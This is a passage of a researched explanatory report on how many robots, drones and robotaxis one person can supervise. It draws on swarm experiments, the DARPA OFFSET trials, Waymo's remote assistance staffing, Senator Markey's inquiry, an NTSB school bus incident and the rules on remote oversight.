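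According to MIT News, shifts with the Predator, an armed US Air Force drone, could last up to 12 hours, and operators spent most of that time watching and waiting. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues reproduced such conditions in a four-hour simulation, described in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. Software scheduled several unmanned vehicles, not always well, and the operator had to act only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Over the four hours, participants became less able to keep their attention on the task. Most of the experiments described so far had sessions of between eight minutes and half an hour, too short to reveal such a decline.

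*Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012) tested alerts as a remedy for boredom. Each participant completed two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted for much of the time, but may not suit those who can stay attentive on their own.

Over-trust is harder to establish from these experiments. Under management by exception, people failed to notice problems, as you would expect if they relied too much on the software. But Cummings and Mitchell didn't measure trust, and people who had lost track of the drones would also have missed problems.

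With little to do, people may also intervene too often. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), researchers at Coventry University had 24 people watch between three and nine simulated driverless cars in a suburban setting. Participants only decided whether a car needed help and, if so, passed it to a separate remote operator, so the researchers could study monitoring without the effect of long interactions. Situation awareness was highest with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. With three, people tended to micromanage and called for help when the car didn't need it.

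Reports of how people performed with nine cars conflict. The journal abstract describes temporary surges to nine as manageable "without significant performance degradation", but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that performance "dropped considerably" at nine and recommends a limit of about five. Both could be true if the drop was noticeable but varied too much among the 24 participants to be statistically significant. Either way, nine is a poor choice for everyday staffing. Participants took 13 seconds on average to respond, and a remote operator would begin to act only after that. Participants also said that too many messages from the cars became a distraction.

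The right message can reduce needless interventions. In a follow-up, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, the display started a timer when a car stopped and showed an alert after ten seconds. These additions led to fewer unnecessary interventions. A stationary car may be waiting at a junction, and a person who can see that the system has detected the stop has less reason to step in.

### Five cars or seventy-six drones?

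Recent studies of cars, like older studies, found that a person who must watch or guide each vehicle can handle only a few. *How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, 2024) reviewed 35 non-military experiments in which one person supervised several robots. Few looked for the point at which extra robots stopped helping, and those that did found it at six or nine robots. Most of the experiments that measured workload used a questionnaire that may be insensitive to changes in the task.

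Professional drone pilots can apparently supervise far more robots. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, studied six pilots at the delivery company Wing, using Wing's interface and simulator. Each pilot supervised about 30 drones in flight for an hour, and later the same day an average of 76. The researchers estimated workload from heart rate, breathing, eye movements and other signals. They had also adapted a workload model to Wing's deliveries, and in this model each extra drone adds less workload than the one before. The model predicted overload in both sessions, but the pilots' estimated workload stayed mostly in the normal range and sometimes fell below it. The pilots correctly answered 93% of questions about the situation with the smaller fleet and 96% with the larger.

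Adams and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make pilots perform worse. For this job, they have a good case that the number of drones isn't what limits the pilot. Wing's drones complete their deliveries without help, and the pilot's main decision is whether to pause further launches. The pilots spent 71% of their screen-viewing time on a display of nearby crewed aircraft, which they had to watch however many drones were flying. Interaction time per drone was close to zero, so the basic formula would give a very large fan-out.

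But each session included one event that did require action, a weather report that changed without an alarm. The pilots were supposed to notice it and pause operations. In the session with about 30 drones, four of the six pilots had not done so when the researchers questioned them more than two minutes later, and three still hadn't after more than five minutes.

This failure mostly doesn't show in the high awareness scores. Two of the three questions in each round asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status or its ability to operate, and the correct answer was nearly always no. A pilot who answered no every time would have got those questions wrong only when the weather made the correct answer yes. The pilots did better in the session with 76 drones, but that session always came second, and Adams and colleagues think the pilots had probably learned to watch for the weather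 report.

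## How can one person command a hundred robots, and what do they stop seeing?

Wing's pilots could supervise 76 drones because they almost never had to deal with an individual drone. Most robots need more direction, but an operator can still save a lot of effort by giving one order to a whole group.

In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis classify forms of command by how quickly the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. They borrow the notation computer scientists use to describe how much longer a program takes when its input gets bigger.

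If the operator draws a search area on a map and the robots divide it among themselves, the operator's effort is the same for any number of robots, written O(1). Setting a route for each robot takes effort proportional to the number of robots, *n*, written O(*n*). The effort grows faster still, O(>*n*), when the robots depend on one another and the operator has to coordinate them by hand. Sycara and Lewis give the example of two robots pushing a box. When one pushes its corner, the box turns, so the operator must get the other robot to straighten it, then return to the first.

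Suppose any order takes 30 seconds to give, and coordinating by hand adds 10 seconds for every pair of robots.

| Form of command | 10 robots | 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| One order to the group | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| A separate order to each robot | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Separate orders, plus coordination of every pair | 12.5 minutes | 14.6 hours |

The last row grows so fast because ten robots form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. That row shows the worst case, in which every robot has to coordinate with every other. If each robot had to coordinate with only its four nearest neighbours, the effort would again be proportional to the number of robots.

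Experiments support the first row. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, cites studies in which neither the operator's workload nor the number of instructions changed significantly with the size of the group, as long as the operator commanded the group as a whole rather than individual robots.

However, a group order can only trigger behaviour that engineers have already built in. Sycara and Lewis describe an experiment in which 32 people helped a simulated swarm gather information that appeared at random places. An algorithm written for that task did better than the people in open surroundings, but among many obstacles and walls, people who could select some of the robots and switch their behaviour did better than the algorithm. So a person is most useful in complicated conditions, but to help there, people had to split up the group.

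In practice, operators also combine group orders with individual help. Suppose a group order takes 30 seconds, and one robot in twenty then needs a minute of individual help. With 100 robots, the operator spends half a minute on the order and five minutes on the exceptions. The group order removes most of the work, but the time spent on exceptions still grows with the number of robots.

### One commander in a mock town

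Between 2017 and 2021, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran OFFSET, a programme to develop large swarms of drones and ground robots for use in cities. Two teams tested their systems in mock towns where the US Army trains for urban combat. One team, led by Raytheon BBN, designed its system for a single operator with up to 250 vehicles, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). The other team aimed for one operator to command more than 150, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023).

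In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the Raytheon BBN team's operators at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The team called its operator the swarm commander. The vehicles were small wheeled rovers and four models of drone, costing about $750 to $3,900 each. They searched the town for printed tags that stood for clues, civilians, hostile fighters and bombs. Some tags could take a vehicle out of play until a "medic" revived it.

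The commander worked in a building with no view of the vehicles and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan of tactics, such as inspecting the outside of a particular building. The commander started each phase of the plan by pressing a virtual button and could issue further tactics during the mission. The commander could assign any tactic to particular vehicles or to a group, or let central software choose nearby vehicles with the right equipment. The vehicles then planned their own routes.

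For much of the work, the commander's effort does not grow with the number of robots (O(1) command). On 16 November, when DARPA brought visitors, the opening plan had eight tactics, and the commander sent out the first wave of vehicles within seconds. In the first 35 minutes, 74 different physical vehicles went out, many more than once.

### How hard the commander worked

Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted 60 or more as overload. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Neural networks, trained on data from people supervising a single simulated aircraft, turned these signals into estimates of mental and physical effort, and of the effort of hearing and speaking.

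Across 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (3.1%) were in the overload range, or about 31 minutes in nearly 17 hours. The commander crossed the overload threshold in eight of the 12 shifts, so the paper's abstract is correct that this happened "frequently", but the longest crossing lasted only four minutes and 15 seconds.

You might expect overload to rise with the number of vehicles. The shift records don't show this:

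| Shift | Commander | Vehicles | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | First | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November, 08:00 | First | About 90 physical, plus simulated | 0.5% |
| 16 November, 10:00 | Second | 91 physical, later 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | Second | Up to 125 simulated, then 81 physical and 30 simulated | 6.1% |
| 17 November, 14:00 | First | 31 physical | 0% |
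| 18 November, 13:30 | Both; only the first measured | 140 physical, 50 simulated | 0% |

The highest share came from a session in a hotel conference room, where rain had forced the team to work with simulated vehicles only. The same commander was almost never overloaded when commanding about 90 real vehicles. Different sensors failed on different days, so small differences between shifts mean little, though these differences are larger.

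What the commander was doing at the time explains the peaks better. The highest single estimate, 70.23, came seven minutes into the visitors' day, when the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still blocked above the crowded launch area, and whether those coming back had finished their work or been put out of play. Later in the same shift, overload lasted for more than three and a half minutes while the commander worked out how many vehicles were still active and how many drones needed new batteries. The longest overload came during a radio network failure, when the team had restarted the system with just 30 simulated vehicles and the commander's orders weren't getting through.

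The commanders' own accounts agree with this. Both said that choosing particular vehicles for a tactic added to their workload. One felt "red lined" when they couldn't trust the automatic selection and had to pick vehicles by hand for every tactic. In one such case, the commander had to launch only simulated drones from a display that mixed them with real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger people standing in the launch area. In the classification's terms, the commanders struggled when they had to switch from O(1) to O(*n*) command.

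The 3.1% is uncertain. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used a fixed average for visual effort, although they expected vision to be one of the main demands of the job. A commander struggling to follow a hundred moving icons would not have scored any higher. Physical effort, however, was sometimes overestimated. Stress raises the heart rate, and the estimates on the visitors' day were too high for someone who was barely moving.

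### How far the "yes" goes

The paper's answer to its title question is "Yes!" There is good evidence that one person can give the orders. One trained operator kept dozens of real vehicles busy in a town the operator couldn't see, in shifts of up to three and a half hours, with wind, radio failures and simulated enemies.

It rests on two people, though, and both had helped build the system. They had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for several hours a week. On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, but at least 12 of them were simulated, because the team had only 91 physical ones. Two days later, 140 physical vehicles took part, with two commanders sharing the work.

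Other people also supported the commander. Safety spotters in the field could see the vehicles. Team members changed the drone batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, and another looked after the central software from elsewhere in the command post. Someone walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive drones that were out of play. A team leader told the commander which tactics to issue, and the experimenter passed on messages from the walkie-talkie. One person gave all the orders, but the site had well under 100 robots per person.

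Adams and colleagues measured effort, stress and fatigue, but didn't test whether the commander could notice a faulty robot. They didn't plant faults, or record how many real ones the commander caught and how long that took. The study provides strong evidence about planning and intervening, two of the supervisor's tasks in Sheridan's account, but little evidence about monitoring, another of those tasks.

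The failures suggest that monitoring was the weak point. On 17 November, in the strongest gusts the team had faced on a shift, some of the older drones began falling out of the sky almost as soon as the mission started. Team members were asking for the drones to come back, but the commander's display wasn't receiving data from the vehicles, and the commander couldn't send the order until the data returned. Later in the shift, several rovers failed to respond as expected, and the commander was overloaded again while checking whether each one had an order and was carrying it out. One commander said afterwards that the team had been "flying blind" in another shift, when it kept giving orders even though the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date.

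### Why the odd one out is hard to find

An operator can spot a faulty robot among a hundred separate ones by looking at enough of them. Spotting one is harder when the robots adjust to one another. In many swarms, each robot repeatedly averages its direction and speed with those of its neighbours, which keeps the group together without central control.

Suppose three drones fly side by side. Two head due north, while the third has a bad motor and veers 30 degrees east. After one round of averaging their headings, all three head 10 degrees east of north. An observer won't be able to pick out the faulty drone, because all three are now off course by the same amount. If the bad motor keeps pulling its drone to the side, the whole group will go on drifting.

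In *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System*, Pang and Liu (2020) showed 50 people videos of six simulated drones, one of which had a damaged motor. In the two scenarios, 11% and 17% of viewers identified the faulty drone from its own movement, and another 51% and 41% detected the fault from the odd behavior of the drones around it. More than a third of viewers in each scenario found neither the drone nor its group, even with only six drones to watch. Viewers still rated the task close to "easy" on average, so an operator's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have found the fault.

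Larger groups give similar results. In *Detecting Swarm Degradation*, Capiola, Johnson and colleagues (2023) repeated an earlier experiment in which people judged whether some robots in a flock had stopped moving with the rest, and how many. The researchers again found that people were "not competent" at either task. A computer analysis of how the robots clustered did track the swarm's actual reliability, so the robots' positions contained information that people couldn't extract by eye.

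People do form an impression of the group as a whole. *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions* (Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 23 people worked with a swarm of 256 simulated robots. Between 5% and 50% of the robots broke down a minute into each trial. Average ratings of the swarm's trustworthiness fell only from 3.67 to 3.09 out of 5 between the mildest and the worst breakdowns, and the effect wasn't statistically significant. The study, which the pandemic cut short, was too small to detect a modest effect. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024) later found that trust did fall as more robots broke down. But an operator can't work out which robot to stop from a general sense that the swarm is doing badly.

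A swarm that is working properly can also look broken for a while. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, had 21 people steer 40 simulated robots around a field to look for targets. Each robot misjudged the ordered direction by a different amount, then corrected itself by averaging with its neighbours every two seconds. Just after an order, the robots pointed in many directions and needed time to agree. A new order given too soon scattered them again. Walker and colleagues call this neglect benevolence, meaning that a swarm may do better if the operator leaves it alone for a time. The fan-out formula instead assumes that a robot's performance only declines while nobody attends to it.

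The same order could therefore have very different effects depending on how far the swarm had settled, which an operator can't easily see on a map. A robot that points the wrong way five seconds after an order may be working normally, but one that still points the wrong way a minute later may have a fault.

These results apply most directly to robots that steer by their neighbours, such as drones in formation and vehicles in traffic. In these groups, the visible problem may be several robots away from its cause. The results apply less directly to packing arms, because an arm with a bad joint won't change how the arms beside it move.

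Having plenty of spare robots doesn't solve this either. Millard (2016) explains in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* that a swarm is hardly affected when a single robot fails completely, but that a partly failed robot can do real harm, and adding more robots doesn't help. This is because the partly failed robot still influences the others.

### What a summary leaves out

Designers handle large fleets by showing the operator less about each robot. *A new paradigm for marine ecological monitoring through swarm intelligence* describes an interface designed to hide how individual robots coordinate within groups of underwater and surface robots. The operator chooses where to monitor and which group behaviour to use, and sees performance indicators, alerts and progress towards the goal.

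That makes sense for giving group orders, but an average can hide a fault in a single robot. If 100 robots have each finished 90% of their work, the average is 90%. If one of them has instead done nothing, the average is 89.1%, a drop that few people would notice and that a slow hour could also cause. With ten robots, the same fault would lower the average to 81%. An average therefore becomes less sensitive to a single bad robot as the fleet grows, which is also when the operator relies on it most.

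A count of available robots doesn't show whether they are doing the right task. The OFFSET commander's display kept a running total of available drones and rovers, and the commander could point at any vehicle to see its battery level, connection and current tactic. All of these could look normal for a rover that was inspecting the wrong wall. Adams and colleagues had to plot "tasked" and "active" vehicles separately in their analysis, because a physical vehicle with an order didn't always carry it out.

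At the other extreme, *ARDebug* is a laboratory tool that films a group of robots and draws each one's internal data over its picture, so a researcher can see when a robot has detected an obstacle that isn't there. It was built for developers testing new behaviour, who have time to study one robot closely, unlike a commander with a hundred vehicles.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how much a person can take in from a view of the whole group. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and viewers had to name its colour. Accuracy showed no clear pattern when the number of drones rose or fell by two or four from one clip to the next. It was lower after an increase of eight than after no change, and higher after a decrease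 of eight. After small decreases, people still reported a higher workload, as if they hadn't yet recovered from the larger group.

Hunt and colleagues note that software could easily report a missing drone, so the test measures how much people can keep track of, not how well they would handle a real failure. The result is still relevant to staffing, because an operator who suddenly takes over a colleague's robots may miss more than the new total would suggest. Hunt and colleagues also note that heat maps and other summaries can reduce workload, but operators often still need to see individual robots to diagnose a fault.

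*FleetScape* is designed to provide both views. Its operator looks down on a miniature 3D model of the site, with layers for the mission, safety and the surroundings, and can take manual control of a single drone before returning to supervise the fleet. Six experienced pilots tried it on simulated building inspections with up to 15 drones, and the layered view helped them stay aware of the situation. However, 15 drones is far fewer than a hundred, and a close-up helps only if the operator has some reason to choose the right robot.

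## How many people oversee today's robotaxi and drone fleets, and what do they do?

Operators of robotaxi fleets rarely have to work out which car needs help, because the car sends them a request. In February 2026 Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, had about 70 people on duty at any time to answer requests from a fleet of 3,000 cars. Much of the public information about this work comes from letters that seven self-driving companies, including Aurora (2026) and Waymo, sent to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts that February and March.

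### How a Waymo car gets help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that comes to road works and can't tell which lane an unusual pattern of cones closes. The car sends a question to the company's remote assistance staff, and software assigns the question to a free agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of request. Meanwhile the car keeps working on the problem. According to Waymo's letter, its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their questions before an agent answers.

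If the car still needs an answer, the agent looks at live video from its outside cameras and a 3D picture of what it has detected. The agent can also rewind the video to see what led up to the problem. The agent might then tell the car which lane is closed, ask it to use a particular lane or, in the most complicated cases, propose a path around an obstacle. The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect and can delay acting on it or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited to follow a proposed path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the car moves on, the agent rejoins the pool and takes the next request, whichever car it comes from. On average, a car gets its advice within "a matter of seconds".

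Sometimes advice isn't enough, and a roadside crew has to come and drive the car away. After a collision, a senior group in the United States, the Event Response Team, deals with the police, the passengers and the tow truck. It can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, although as of February nobody had used that tool outside training. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance in Austin, Texas, until a police officer got in and drove it out of the way.

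Waymo stresses that its own software always does the steering and braking, but a car may still need an answer from a human agent before it can continue. In a filing, Waymo (2026) told California regulators that its cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but may ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The car then waits for a reply, usually only briefly, but during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, requests arrived faster than agents could answer them.

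Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that these agents are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote operators. They aren't drivers by the industry's definition, which depends on who performs the driving task in real time. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo against that definition in 2025 and found that its practices complied. Still, an agent who proposes a path, or tells a waiting car that it may go, makes a decision that a driver would normally make.

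### What does 43 cars per agent mean?

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars driving more than 4 million miles a week. That is about 43 cars per agent, but many of those cars are parked or charging at any moment.

Mileage gives a better idea of the agents' workload. The fleet drives four million miles a week, so each hour it covers about 23,800 miles, or 340 miles for every agent on duty.

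| Assumed average speed | Cars moving at a typical moment | Moving cars per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | about 950 | 14 |
| 15 mph | about 1,590 | 23 |

These are averages over a whole week, so the number of moving cars per agent will be higher at busy times unless Waymo puts more agents on duty. The company says it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing.

Waymo's ratio of cars to agents reflects how much help the cars request, and none of these numbers measures how closely people watch the cars. Waymo's agents don't monitor a car or group of cars for trouble. They probably couldn't watch 14 to 23 cars well anyway, since people in Coventry University's simulation monitored best with five to seven. If the cars requested help half as often, Waymo could double the number of cars per agent without anyone watching less than before.

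The car therefore has to notice most problems itself. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars after robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

California's data give a rough idea of how often robotaxis need help. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in the state 161,824 times over 33.3 million miles between July and September 2026. That is one stop every 206 miles on average, or about one every ten hours for a car averaging 20 mph.

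If the same rate applied to Waymo's February mileage, each agent would handle fewer than two such stops an hour. Each answer takes seconds, so agents would be idle nearly all the time. Either the count leaves out most of the work or Waymo has a lot of spare capacity, and probably both.

The count leaves out some of the agents' work, such as checking whether a car is clean or occupied and answering queries from moving cars. A 2024 decision by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) requires companies to report fleet totals only for stops that last at least 30 seconds and that the car can't end without outside help. If Hubbard's figure uses that threshold, it also excludes shorter stops that agents resolved. The count may also include stops where the car didn't need help. Waymo told the CPUC that it sometimes needs an expert to review a stop to determine whether the car needed the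 help it received.

Some spare capacity makes sense, since requests come in bursts.

### Will the ratio rise as the fleet grows?

Waymo's fleet has grown by about half since February, to 4,488 cars. The company aims to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). There is no public count of agents for the current fleet. If 70 agents were still on duty, there would be 64 cars per agent. To keep the February ratio, Waymo would need about 105 agents on duty now and 467 for a fleet of 20,000.

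Waymo expects to need fewer agents per car as its software improves. It told Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially and that it expected them to keep falling. Hubbard's figures show no further fall in California, where there were 4.9 remote assistance stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Rides fell by 3% between those quarters, but miles rose by 18%, so the number of stops rose too. Nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger, so empty cars also take up agents' time.

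Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and stops may change differently from requests overall. But if the rate per mile stays the same, a fleet that drives five times as far will need roughly five times as much help.

Better software can still greatly reduce some kinds of request. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles. After it improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles, that share fell to about 6%. These are shares of all interactions, so they don't show how much the total number fell.

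### What Senator Markey's investigation found

Markey wrote to the seven companies on 3 February 2026 and published his findings on 31 March. Every company refused to disclose how often people intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Waymo called the figure a trade secret. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said comparisons could mislead because companies don't measure sessions in a standard way.

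May Mobility's point is valid, but outsiders can't estimate a company's fan-out without this number. Waymo also classed its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, although its letter gave the number of agents on duty and the size of the fleet.

The companies were more open about what their remote staff can do. The delays below are the times information takes to travel one way between the car and the operator, and don't include the time the operator takes to respond.

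| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Advise; a US team can prompt a stopped car to creep at 2 mph | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Advise, change the route, and drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | Up to 333 ms |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the car's own | 100–140 ms, up to 500 ms |
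| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured advice | 200 ms |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | Not disclosed |

Markey's report treats the variation in delays as a safety risk and criticises the longer delay for Waymo's agents in the Philippines, who make up about half the total. An extra tenth of a second matters little for a stationary car waiting for advice when the agent needs several seconds to look at the scene and reply.

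Delay matters much more when a person is driving. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and a car at 10 mph covers about 1.3 metres in that time. According to Tesla's letter, staff take direct control only after every other option has failed, and only when the car is stationary or barely moving. Tesla also checks the connection quality first. It didn't disclose its delay, though the figure would be more useful for Tesla than for any of the other companies. Its robotaxi fleet still had only 59 cars in June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026).

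The report also objects that Waymo's agents in the Philippines need only a local driving licence. Waymo replies that it trains them on the road rules of the places where its cars operate and keeps the most complex tasks in the United States. All of its agents must requalify every six months.

Shifts and breaks also vary by company. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, day or night, for three or four days at a time. May Mobility's staff work shifts of seven and three-quarter hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. At Waymo, an agent who feels tired can log out at any time, and software sends the next request to someone else. This is easy to arrange because the agents work as a pool, so no car depends on a particular person.

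Zoox tracks how busy its operators are. If they have too much to do, it brings in more staff, moves requests to another centre or takes some robotaxis out of service.

Senator Markey's report concludes that no federal standards govern remote helpers for autonomous vehicles. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he asked federal safety officials to investigate.

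### The wrong answer at a school bus

The companies all told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows where that protection can fail. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account of it, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

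Just before eight in the morning, a school bus in Texas stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. State law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus too, and nobody crashed.

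The NTSB hasn't determined the cause, but the agent may have misread the video. Markey's report suggests two other possible explanations, that the agent didn't have a US licence or saw an out-of-date picture, but neither looks likely. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's overseas staffing wasn't the cause. The bus was stopped with its signals on, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene.

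Waymo designs its cars to refuse a path that is unsafe in current conditions and tests this with every software release. Zoox promises in its letter that a robotaxi won't act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". A car can check a proposed path against its sensor data, as Waymo's car did when it waited for the cyclist. At the school bus, however, the agent was answering a question about what the sensors showed, which the car had sent because its software was uncertain. The car had much less evidence for rejecting that answer than for rejecting an unsafe path, and the lane ahead may have looked clear.

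The car was also behaving correctly until the agent replied. The agent's advice may have caused the car's error and did not correct it, although the car might eventually have driven on anyway.

A month earlier, Waymo had told federal regulators that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software after similar incidents with school buses. The NTSB is also investigating a Waymo car that passed another stopped Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

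### Chinese robotaxis and delivery drones

Some Chinese companies give remote staff more direct control. *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) says that Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide use teleoperation, in which a person remotely drives one car at a time. A company that relies on teleoperation needs more staff for the same number of interventions.

China's transport ministry also set a staffing minimum in trial guidelines it issued in December 2023. A fully driverless taxi may operate without a safety officer on board if the city agrees, but the company must then have at least one remote safety officer for every three cars. Under that rule, Waymo would have needed about 320 to 530 people on duty, instead of 70, for the cars it had moving at a typical moment in February.

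The difference doesn't mean that Chinese cars get four to eight times as much attention when something goes wrong. An officer responsible for three cars can follow all of them and may notice a problem that a car hasn't detected, but if two cars get stuck at the same time, one has to wait. Waymo's pool of 70 people can help 70 cars at once, but nobody follows a car that hasn't sent a request for help.

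Delivery drones need another kind of supervision. A Wing pilot's decision whether to pause launches covers the whole fleet, so a mistake can affect every drone. A robotaxi agent deals with one car at a time, so a mistake such as the one at the school bus affects only that car.

### What the law requires

Most rules on remote supervision specify what the person must be able to do and let the company decide how many vehicles each person supervises. China is unusual in setting a limit of three cars per person.

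In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for driverless cars, and its testing rules include training for remote operators. The California Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. For each stop of two minutes or more, it requires a company to report where the car was, whether it blocked a traffic lane or emergency vehicles, and how the stop ended. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, driverless cars have also had to carry a voice link between emergency crews and a remote human operator since July 2026.

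The California DMV planned to finalise further rules in 2026. Its proposal would replace reports on how often test cars drop out of automated driving with other data, including notices police issue when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Regulators would learn more about how the cars behave, but the proposal wouldn't limit how many cars one person can handle.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires every driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can shut it down remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. If the car can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough information to decide. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, and the law doesn't set a ratio of supervisors to vehicles.

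The German law also turns the companies' promise to reject bad advice into a legal duty. The car must check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the car must refuse it and move to a minimal risk condition, such as stopping safely at the roadside. But a car that misunderstands the scene could still miss the danger, as may have happened in Austin.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's standard rules for small drones, known as Part 107, require the crew to keep the drone in sight and don't let a pilot fly more than one at a time without a waiver. Delivery companies therefore need individual approvals to fly large fleets over long distances.

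In August 2025 the agency proposed a general rule, known as Part 108, for flights beyond the operator's sight. Under the proposal, the company would be responsible for the whole operation through a named supervisor, and flight coordinators would oversee the drones. A company with a delivery permit could have up to 100 active drones, and a larger fleet would need a certificate, which involves closer scrutiny. The 100-drone limit applies to the company's whole fleet, not to each coordinator.

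Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot unexpected behaviour, override its output and stop it, and they must be aware of the tendency to rely too much on automation. Agents who only answer questions wouldn't meet all of these requirements, because they aren't looking for unexpected behaviour. A company would need other staff or monitoring tools to do that.

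However, Article 14 doesn't apply directly to robotaxis or most drones. For products under EU vehicle and aviation law, the Act requires the European Commission to take these requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. As adopted, Article 14 can apply directly to some other robots, such as factory machines whose AI performs a safety function and needs outside assessment. The original deadline for AI in such products was August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028.

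## What happened when whole robotaxi fleets stalled at once?

A shared pool of remote agents works well when cars' requests for help arrive at different times. Twice in recent years, large numbers of robotaxis have stopped in a single evening. In San francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests faster than people could answer them. In Wuhan, China, in March 2026, at least 100 cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road, and police blamed a "system failure".

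### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait at the junction for an agent to confirm that it is safe to go.

The fullest record comes from Waymo's filing with the CPUC and from the city's answer to it, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency departments. Together they give this sequence:

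| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights go dark. By Waymo's account, its cars cope without notable trouble for several hours. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it. |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power. Emergency dispatchers begin calling its hotline. |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level, and answers slow down. |
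| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out for a call near 7th Street. A stopped Waymo car blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units. At 5:53 a dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo. |
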